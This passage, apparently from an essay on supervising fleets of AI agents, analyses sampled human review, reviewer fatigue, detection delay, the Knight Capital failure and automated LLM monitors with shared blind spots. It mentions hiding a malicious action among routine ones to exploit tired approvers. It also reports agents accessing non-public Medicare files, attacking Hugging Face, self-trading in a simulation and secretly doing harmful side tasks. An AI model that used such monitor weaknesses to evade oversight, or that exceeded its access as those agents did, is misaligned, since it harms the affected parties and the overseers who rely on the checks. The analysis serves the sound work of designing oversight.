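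In tests by Angell and colleagues, the estimates matched those from plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison did not cover the rarest behaviour, because it excluded requests with no harmful answers. By the rule of three, 10,000 safe answers show only that the probability of a harmful one is below 3 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are below one in a billion, which plain repetition on that scale can't confirm.

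They also found that an estimate for one request may be a poor guide to a similar one. A question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings had a 19% chance. A firm would therefore have to test many versions of each request, and it would need the model's weights, which firms that rent a model usually don't have. The experiments also covered only single answers, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps.

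A firm can use forecasting to estimate whether a known type of failure will happen once a year or a hundred times a day, which may take years to establish by sampling. Forecasting can't identify the individual failures in last week's log, so people still have to find them.

### When the reviewer misses what is there

The rule of three assumes that a reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. Let *d* be the share that the reviewer does recognise. A random action then produces a recognised failure with probability *pd*, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* actions is

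1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

If the reviewer catches only half of the failures in the sample (*d* = 0.5), the 300,000 actions that gave a 95% chance of finding a 1-in-100,000 failure give only a 78% chance. Restoring the 95% chance takes 600,000 actions and 50,000 hours. After a clean sample, the upper bound on the failure rate also rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). The formula holds only if the reviewer's misses are independent of one another.

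Rarity itself probably lowers *d*. In the 30,000-agent example, 1,500 reviewers together encounter one serious failure a week. An individual reviewer would encounter one about every 10,000 shifts, or roughly 40 years of work, and would otherwise find that everything was fine. Naito writes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Naito cites earlier research for this, since *Flow-by-Flow* is theoretical and contains no experiment.

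Reviewers are also less careful when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. A firm that doubled its reviewers' quotas to keep up with its agents could expect *d* to fall, and might gain little from the extra reading.

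It may not be clear what counts as a failure. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a firm that had not decided what counts as a failure would struggle to measure how many its reviewers missed.

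### A model of a tired approver

Turan's main subject is fatigue. In the simulation, an automated guard scores each of the 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. The person's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on a capacity *C*:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

An approver with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the chance of catching one falls to 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied how many actions the guard sent to the approver and counted the dangerous ones that either the guard or the tired approver let through.

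| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for approval is worse because most of the extra actions are harmless and use up attention the approver needs for the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for approval, an attack hidden behind 50 of them had a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

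These numbers come from a formula, not from observing human approvers. Turan says the result follows from assuming that approvers tire in this way. The formula overstates their performance by treating a fresh approver as perfect, but may understate it in other respects, since it makes no allowance for breaks. The miss rates are also high because Turan chose a difficult set of actions.

The formula can still illustrate how fatigue might affect sampled review. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each action reads 96 in an eight-hour shift. If reviewers recovered fully overnight, they would recognise an average of 57% of failures over the shift with a capacity of 25, and 78% with a capacity of 50. At 57%, the 1,500 reviewers would recognise one serious failure about every twelve days, although their sample contained one a week.

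### What developers do when they oversee agents

Some evidence exists about how people supervise agents in practice, but it doesn't include miss rates. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Before an agent started, the developers restricted what it could do. They also planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. Only the review of results resembles sampled review.

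The developers struggled to review code they hadn't written and looked for shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. This is sensible for someone with a deadline, but *d* could then be close to zero for faults the tests don't cover, however many changes the developer approves.

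Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, and all of them were supervising agents that did their own work. Professional reviewers of a fleet might be more careful or more bored. The interviewers deliberately chose experienced users at well-resourced organisations and expect others to have more trouble.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses these interviews and older research on automation to argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. People who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also lose track of what the system is doing and eventually lose the skills needed to correct it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator of a reliable machine gets the least practice and has to step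 in only when something unusual goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and giving them work that preserves their expertise. Their position paper doesn't measure how much any of these steps would raise the share of failures that reviewers catch. Rotation would help with tiredness within a shift, but it seems less likely to help a reviewer who has never seen a serious failure.

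### Review-load thresholds

A firm can work out in advance when it will ask too much of its reviewers. Naito writes the condition for proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that need review in a period, *L* is the time each one takes and *C* is the reviewers' total time. For the 1% sample, *V* is 144,000 actions a day and *L* is five minutes, so *C* has to be at least 12,000 hours. If the fleet doubled and the staff did not, the reviewers would have to leave half the sample unread or spend half as long on each action.

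Hiring postpones the problem, but only briefly if the load keeps compounding. If the load grows by a rate *g* each year, multiplying capacity by κ buys an extra

log κ / log(1 + *g*)

years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years, and cutting the load permanently by 95% buys 11.4. For a fleet that doubled every year, doubling the staff would buy one year. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the load exceeds capacity, so Naito prefers limits on the work that enters review.

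Naito has not fitted this model to data. It applies to institutions such as patent offices that can't control how much people submit. A firm with its own fleet is in a better position because it decides how many agents to run. In the example, it could run no more than 20 agents for each reviewer on duty. The firm would lose much of the cost advantage of using agents, so firms may be reluctant to adopt such a rule.

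The threshold also depends on more than total hours. A reviewer may have time to open 96 records in a shift but enough concentration to review only 50, and timesheets would not show the difference.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A firm can estimate *d* by planting known failures in the review queue without telling reviewers which records they are. It would copy some genuine records, alter each one to contain a violation, and add them to the copies that reviewers read, leaving the original log untouched. The share of planted failures that reviewers report is an estimate of *d*.

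If reviewers report 70 of 100 planted errors, *d* is about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The firm can then use *d* to correct its other figures. If the same reviewers also reported 14 real failures, the sample probably contained about 20. Even a reviewer who finds all of 30 planted errors might still miss up to 10% of such errors in the long run, by the rule of three.

The firm can also use planted errors to find when reviewers tire. It could plant 100 in the first hours of reviewers' shifts and 100 in the last. If the reviewers found 90 of the early ones and 70 of the late ones, the gap of 20 points would be more than three times its standard error, and the firm would have good reason to shorten the shifts or reduce the quota. Repeating the test at several workloads would give the firm a measured curve to use in place of the one Turan assumed.

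How often the firm plants errors may change the result. Suppose each of the 1,500 reviewers gets one planted error a week, or one in every 480 records. If real failures occur once in a million records, planting makes failures about 2,000 times as common in the queue, and reviewers who expect to find something may look harder. If reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones and the firm keeps planting them, the higher *d* also applies to real failures, because reviewers are just as alert when one comes along. But if the firm plants errors for a month and then stops, that month's *d* will overstate how well the reviewers do afterwards.

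The estimate covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated price list as the agents could find every planted unauthorised payment and still approve every wrong price.

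## Harm that is complete before the sample is read

A reviewer who recognises every failure can still be too late to prevent harm. Sampled review limits harm only if it is faster than the damage, and agents speed up the damage but not the review.

The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until a reviewer recognises it. It consists of the wait for the next review and, if one review isn't conclusive, the time needed to gather enough evidence that something has changed. The firm then has to react by finding the cause, halting the agents or withdrawing their access.

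### How long detection takes

Nagaraj and Lee give the expected detection delay as

Δ(1/2 + log(1/α)/D).

Δ is the time between reviews, or looks. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so the next look comes Δ/2 later on average. α is the false-alarm level, roughly the chance of a false alarm that the firm will accept at each look. D is the average evidence from each look once the failure has started. This evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the records' probability if the fleet is failing to their probability if it is not.

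The formula describes a reviewer who keeps a running total of this evidence, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches log(1/α). Since each look adds D on average, the alarm takes about log(1/α)/D looks. If α is 0.001, the total must reach 6.9, so a reviewer who gains 3.45 per look needs about two looks.

Suppose a firm reviews its agents once a day and needs two reviews' worth of evidence to detect a failure. The expected delay is 24 × (1/2 + 2), or 60 hours, which is too late to stop a failure that does its damage in one hour. Even if a single review were conclusive, the firm would learn of the failure an average of 12 hours after it began. A daily review would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling within that hour.

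The formula is an approximation that works best when the reviewer needs many looks. A reviewer certain to be convinced by the second daily look would reach that look after 36 hours on average, while the formula gives 60. The error is at most about one interval, and daily review is still too slow in this example.

### Reading more, and reading more often

For a reviewer who reads *n* random actions at each look, D depends on how far the failure rate has moved. If it rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the reviewer recognises every failure,

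D = *n*[*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))].

The table applies this to a fleet whose failure rate is normally 1%. The reviewer reads 100 actions a day, either all at once or about four every hour, and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 6.9.

| Failure rate after the change | Expected delay with one daily review | Expected delay with hourly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.1 days | 17.7 days |
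| 5% | 52 hours | 41 hours |
| 30% | 14 hours | 2.6 hours |

Hourly reviews hardly help with the small change, because the reviewer has to read about 1,800 actions to be confident of it on any schedule. They help a great deal with the large change, because most of the delay was spent waiting for the next review. A firm therefore has to read more actions to find small changes sooner, but it can find large ones sooner by reading the same number more often. The hourly schedule raises somewhat more false alarms, since the running total has more chances to cross the threshold.

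A busy fleet can still produce many failures during a shorter delay. At a million actions a day, a 30% failure rate produces about 177,000 failures in 14 hours and 33,000 in 2.6 hours. If the agents worked ten times as fast and the review schedule stayed the same, both numbers would be ten times as large.

If the records look the same whether or not the fleet is failing, D is zero and the delay is infinite. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what those operations affect. If the agent starts deleting from the main copy of the code instead of a scratch copy, and the count stays the same, no number of such monitors will detect the change.

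### The timing condition

Detection is useful if the firm can act before the damage reaches a limit it cares about. Let *g*₀ be the distance to that limit when the failure starts and ν the rate at which the failure closes it. The time to reach the limit is *g*₀/ν, and Nagaraj and Lee's condition is

expected detection delay + reaction time < *g*₀/ν.

If a firm can tolerate $1 million in misdirected payments and a fault misdirects $50,000 a minute, the firm has 20 minutes to notice the fault and stop it.

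Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose ratio of borrowing to capital is two units below a limit and rising by 0.1 units a second, so it will reach the limit in 20 seconds. A monitor checks the agent every tenth of a second, but each check provides little evidence (D is 0.2), so with α at 0.001 it needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds. The firm takes another 0.05 seconds to react and stops the agent before it has used a fifth of its margin. If the monitor checked every 30 seconds instead, the formula would give a delay of more than 17 minutes.

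They call this a Nyquist condition, after the signal-processing rule that an instrument must sample a signal often enough to reconstruct it. An agent can pass the limit between checks, however accurate each check is.

Meeting the condition narrowly isn't enough, because 20 seconds is only the time the agent would take if its borrowing rose perfectly steadily. If random fluctuations over one second have a standard deviation *s*, the probability that the agent reaches the limit within *w* seconds is

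Φ((ν*w* − *g*₀)/(*s*√*w*)) + exp(2ν*g*₀/*s*²) Φ((−ν*w* − *g*₀)/(*s*√*w*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose *s* is 0.2. If detection and reaction together take 3.55 seconds, the agent reaches the limit first about once in 100,000 failures. If they take 15 seconds, which still satisfies the condition, it does so about a third of the time.

### Actions that cannot be undone

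The trading agent in this example can reduce its borrowing again, and a programmer can discard edits that a coding agent made in a separate copy of the code. Other actions are irreversible. The recipient of a disclosed secret keeps it, and a firm can't recall a completed payment without the payee's cooperation.

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.11 concerns losses from irreversible actions. In an ordinary period, each agent has a small probability φ₀ of taking an action that causes a loss θ. When a common shock occurs, the probability rises to φ for a share *g* of the fleet. Prevention of strength *c*, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the increase. In a very large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

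θφ₀ + θ*g*(φ − φ₀)(1 − *c*)*p*ₛ/(1 − τ).

As in their earlier theorem, *p*ₛ is the probability of a shock, and the average covers the worst 1 − τ of periods.

Suppose each wrong payment costs $10,000 and an agent sends one in 0.1% of ordinary periods. In 3% of periods, a shock hits 80% of the fleet, and each affected agent has a 50% chance of sending a wrong payment. The average loss in the worst 5% of periods is then about $2,400 per agent. Prevention that removed 90% of the increase caused by the shock would cut the loss to about $250, and halving the exposed share of the fleet would cut it to about $1,200. The formula has no term for review after the act, so reading every record later would not reduce the calculated loss.

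Nagaraj and Lee assume that reviewers act only after the irreversible action and leave its probability unchanged, so their theorem isn't evidence that review is powerless. The assumption is true by definition for any single payment, but a faulty fleet may send thousands, and a reviewer who sees the first few can prevent the others. If a fault misdirects 100 payments a minute for an hour, a firm that stops it after ten minutes prevents 5,000 of the 6,000. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it considers a single period in which each agent either acts or doesn't.

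Nagaraj and Lee also consider the chance of at least one irreversible event over a time *T*. If such events occur at an average rate Λ, that chance is 1 − exp(−Λ*T*). At one event per 1,000 days, it is 31% over a year, whatever the monitoring. They assume that monitoring can't change Λ, which excludes cases where a reviewer notices an agent behaving oddly and shuts it down before it does something irreversible. Brokers who offend have often offended before, and agents may also give some warning. The result is therefore most convincing for sudden failures that leave no earlier trace.

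### Approval before the act

The assumption that review cannot intercept an action fails if some time passes between an agent's decision and the action taking effect. A firm can create this interval with a confirmation step, a delay before payments settle, or a staging area where changes wait before going live. If the interval is longer than the detection delay and reaction time combined, the firm can treat the action as reversible. Nagaraj and Lee classify such delays as prevention because they change what the agent can do, so their theorem formally still holds. But somebody still has to review the pending action, and every weakness of human reviewers still applies.

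If a person approves each payment and catches 70% of the wrong ones, the firm's loss falls by 70%. But approving every action takes far more staff than sampling.

A firm could instead hold all of a day's payments overnight and read a random 20. If a shared fault has corrupted 30% of them, the reviewer is almost certain to see one and can cancel the whole batch before any money leaves. The delay makes fleet-wide faults harmless as well as easy to detect, but every customer has to wait a day. It doesn't help catch one wrong payment in 100,000, which will almost certainly go out unread.

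### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American broker-dealer Knight Capital caused harm faster than people could stop it. The software was not a language model, but it acted at machine speed while people watched. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

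Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg instead.

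Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. When Power Peg ran in 2012, it didn't detect that customers' orders had been filled and kept sending more orders.

The defective code processed 212 small customer orders. The router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute.

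Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff quickly saw a large position building up at the open, in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit within the first second. But Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened and couldn't stop new orders. It also didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when volume was high. The staff could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

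Nearly all of the 45 minutes was therefore reaction time, which more frequent reviews would not have shortened. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well.

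Knight could reverse its trades only by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold, and the loss was the cost of doing so. It could not change the prices that other people had already paid. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### Checks before each order

Securities law required brokers to screen for such orders before they reached the market, rather than leave them to later review. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, for broker-dealers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. Firms had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011 and the rest from November. Firms need controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders from entering the market, including duplicates and orders beyond set limits on price or size. The controls must also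 prevent orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold.

The controls have to work before an order reaches the market, so a firm can't meet these requirements by reading a sample of yesterday's orders. Rule 3110 lets supervisors choose which transactions to review in detail, and the Market Access Rule adds a check on every order. Periodic human review still serves to test the controls. Firms must regularly review how effective the controls are, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

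Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year. It had checks at earlier stages of its order handling, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It capped the prices of some orders, but not those that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212. When its staff reviewed the firm's controls, they didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

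Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

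Early experiments suggest that checks before each order also work on language-model agents, though they prevent some legitimate trades. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models traded in a simulated market for 12 minutes at a time. In some sessions they acted as market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time. With no checks and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, and surveillance rules could flag this only afterwards. With checks before each order, it never traded with itself, because the checks rejected any order that would have matched one of its own.

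The checks also reduced Sonnet's intended trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders they rejected, only 16 would have made the agent trade with itself. Another 63 broke a separate limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once. A firm might therefore keep most of the benefit and lose less trading by choosing its limits carefully, although the simulation can't show how much it would lose in a real market.

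The Market Access Rule covers only orders sent to a market. An agent that issues refunds, emails customers or deletes files can do irreversible damage just as quickly, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check those actions first.

### How long faults in AI systems have lasted

Developers of AI systems have taken much longer than 45 minutes to discover some failures. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it in September. The delay before OpenAI learned of the access was far longer than the 11 days between the first messages on the July message board that led to the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI could not undo the access after learning of it.

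Faults that only make a model's answers worse can also last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Corrected routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
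| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Change in how the model picks words, which exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that the second and third faults affected. The first fault spread on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used its coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

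Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. The company had been running standard tests, checking some answers by hand and trying changes on small groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms varied between platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

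A larger sample would not have been enough by itself. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a random sample of 375 has a 95% chance of including a misrouted one, but a reviewer cannot easily tell a misrouted answer from an ordinary poor one. Suppose reviewers judged 1,000 answers a day and marked 10% of normal answers and 30% of misrouted ones as poor. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of answers marked poor would rise only from 10% to 10.16%. By the delay formula, reviewers would need about 16 months to be confident of that change, compared with about two days if 16% of requests were misrouted.

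## Automated reviewers that make the same mistakes

A firm that can't hire enough people to read its agents' records can have a program read all of them and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This program, called an automated reviewer, is often a language model itself. It can keep up with the volume and shorten the detection delay. But if it runs on a model like the one the agents use, it may miss the errors they make.

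### From record to human reader

The automated reviewer reads the record of an agent's steps alongside the firm's rules and scores how suspicious the record looks. If the score is above the firm's threshold, the record goes to a person, who decides whether the agent broke a rule. FINRA's keyword searches work the same way, but with a list of words instead of a model.

A reviewer needs to check about 1,800 actions to be confident that a failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. At 100 actions a day, that takes about 18 days. A fleet that takes a million actions a day produces 1,800 in under three minutes, so a program that read every action and judged each as well as a person would could notice the change almost at once.

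The threshold for flagging an action determines how much work is left for people. The example fleet of 30,000 agents took 14.4 million actions a day, about 14 of which caused serious harm. Suppose the automated reviewer flags 90% of those failures and 0.1% of the harmless actions. Each day it would flag about 13 failures and 14,400 harmless actions, which 150 people could read at five minutes per action. They would receive about 90 failures a week, whereas the 1% random sample needed 1,500 people and contained about one a week. But only one flagged action in 1,100 would be a failure, so the work would still be monotonous. With a higher threshold, the reviewer would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

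Anthropic passes only about 50 cases a week to people, which requires either a very strict threshold or several stages of filtering. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage pipeline, which the company expanded after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They send anything worrying to automated investigators that are more expensive to run, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and its full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is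 false. Together, these two steps could take up to an hour, and Knight Capital lost $460 million in less time than that.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For its newer Astra model, the requirement covers all use with tools. Before it expanded the monitoring, OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of its agents' activity that these requirements cover.

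### Writing the record down once

Automated review becomes expensive when records are long and a firm has many rules, especially if it later adds a rule and wants to check old records against it. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid rereading the records for each rule. A model called the writer reads each record once, without access to the rules, and produces a short factual account of what the agent did, called a ledger. A second model, the reader, then checks the ledger against one rule at a time, without access to the original record, and scores it from 1 to 10.

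They used Gemma 4, a model with 12 billion weights, for both jobs, and tested it on 900 records from three benchmarks. In one of these, SHADE-Arena, half of the agents had secretly completed a harmful side task. Writing a ledger for a SHADE-Arena record took about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and each check of the ledger took about 2,100. Checking the full record took about 30,000 tokens for every rule. The cost of checking *k* rules is therefore about

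32,000 + 2,100*k* with a ledger, and 30,000*k* without one.

The ledger uses slightly more tokens for one rule and fewer for two or more. For eight rules, it uses about 49,000 tokens instead of 240,000. This saving depends on checking the rules separately. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single request in another test, rereading the full record used about as many tokens as the ledger and was about as accurate.

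The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a rule-breaking record scores higher than one that breaks no rule, with ties counting as half. A reader that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have 1.

| Test | Reading the ledger | Reading the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that combine several facts, such as "email only people the user mentioned" (SHADE-Arena) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
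| Rules against single actions, worded without tool names (τ-bench) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

On the rules that combine several facts, the ledger reader also outperformed a larger, 31-billion-weight model that read the full records. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% of compliant records, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations, the larger model 45%, and the small model reading full records 6%. At that false-alarm rate, a firm with 100,000 records a day could still get nearly 10,000 false alarms daily, which would take people more than 800 hours to read.

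The ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long files or command outputs, or when a rule depended on what a message said. They also sometimes left out details that a rule needed. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and found that the ledger recorded that detail next to the action in 71% of cases. If a ledger omits the amount of a payment, every later check that depends on the amount will fail, however many readers the firm uses. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original records and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

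### When two reviewers miss the same failure

A firm worried about misses might run a second automated reviewer on every record. If each reviewer misses 10% of failures and their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. The share is higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same failures.

For a randomly chosen failure, let *A* be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and let *B* be the same for the second. Both miss it when *AB* is 1. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so if each reviewer misses a share *m* of failures,

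P(both miss) = *m*² + Cov(*A*, *B*).

*A* and *B* each have variance *m*(1 − *m*). If their correlation is ρ, their covariance is ρ*m*(1 − *m*), and

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table applies other values of ρ to the 30,000-agent fleet, which has about 100 serious failures a week.

| Correlation between misses | Failures both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Failures missed each week |
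|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 6 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

Adding more reviewers may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because no reviewer on this model can recognise 5.3% of failures, while each reviewer independently misses 5% of the remaining failures. Two reviewers together would then miss 5.5% of all failures, and ten would still miss 5.3%. Ten independent reviewers that each missed 10% would together miss one failure in ten billion.

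A firm can measure ρ by planting known failures, as it would to test human reviewers. If two automated reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted failures, and they have 55 misses in common, ρ is 0.5. The test is easy to run because a program can read 1,000 records quickly.

### The detection floor

A firm could also average the reviewers' scores. Averaging removes errors that differ between reviewers but not errors they share. Suppose *N* reviewers' scores each contain noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two scores has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²/*N* multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, which equals

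σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

As *N* grows, this variance falls towards *r*σ². If *r* is 0.5, five reviewers reduce it to 60% of one reviewer's variance, and a hundred reduce it to 50.5%. No number of these reviewers can reduce it below 50%, the level that two independent reviewers would reach.

Nagaraj and Lee call this limit a non-diversifiable detection floor, by analogy with the losses that a fleet can't reduce by adding agents. In their example, a fifth monitor that reads the same audit log as the other four adds almost nothing, because an error in the log would mislead all five.

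The floor also limits how much extra reviewers can shorten the detection delay. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the evidence from each look is inversely proportional to the noise variance. Their trading monitor, which checked every tenth of a second, needed about 3.5 seconds to detect a failure. Ten such monitors with independent noise would need about 0.4 seconds. With *r* at 0.5, even an unlimited number would need about 1.8 seconds.

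Nagaraj and Lee stress that shared noise slows detection without preventing it. This is true in their model because the noise is new at every look, so repeated looks eventually reveal the failure. But a language model's blind spot may be the same every time. If an automated reviewer wrongly classifies a certain kind of payment as allowed, it will approve that payment at every look, and repeated looks will never reveal the failure.

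### Judges that resemble the models they judge

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are and whether that similarity affects how one model grades another.

The measure has to allow for accuracy, because two good models will often agree just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right 81% of the time. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Their measure, CAPA (κₚ), has the same form as Tieman and Markou's score but calculates the expected agreement differently. For two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for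 the wrong ones, or 52%. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, κₚ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match, whereas an earlier measure, error consistency, counted any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if their first choices differ. Like the simple baseline in Kim and colleagues' study, CAPA assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. This matters little to a firm, since a failure that both reviewers miss does the same damage whatever the reason they missed it.

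To test the effect on grading, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Without an answer key, the judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. After adjusting for the accuracy of the judged model, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice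 version the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

They also compared 130 models on two benchmarks, grouping them by accuracy and measuring how similar each model was to other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. A firm that runs its agents on the best available model and reviews their work with another company's best model may therefore get two models that make unusually similar mistakes.

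Better models also make fewer mistakes, which counteracts the greater similarity of their errors. If two reviewers' miss rates fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of failures that both missed would still fall, from 3.7% to 3.1%. With no change in the correlation, it would have fallen to 1.7%. Greater similarity can therefore cancel much of the benefit of better reviewers without making them worse overall.

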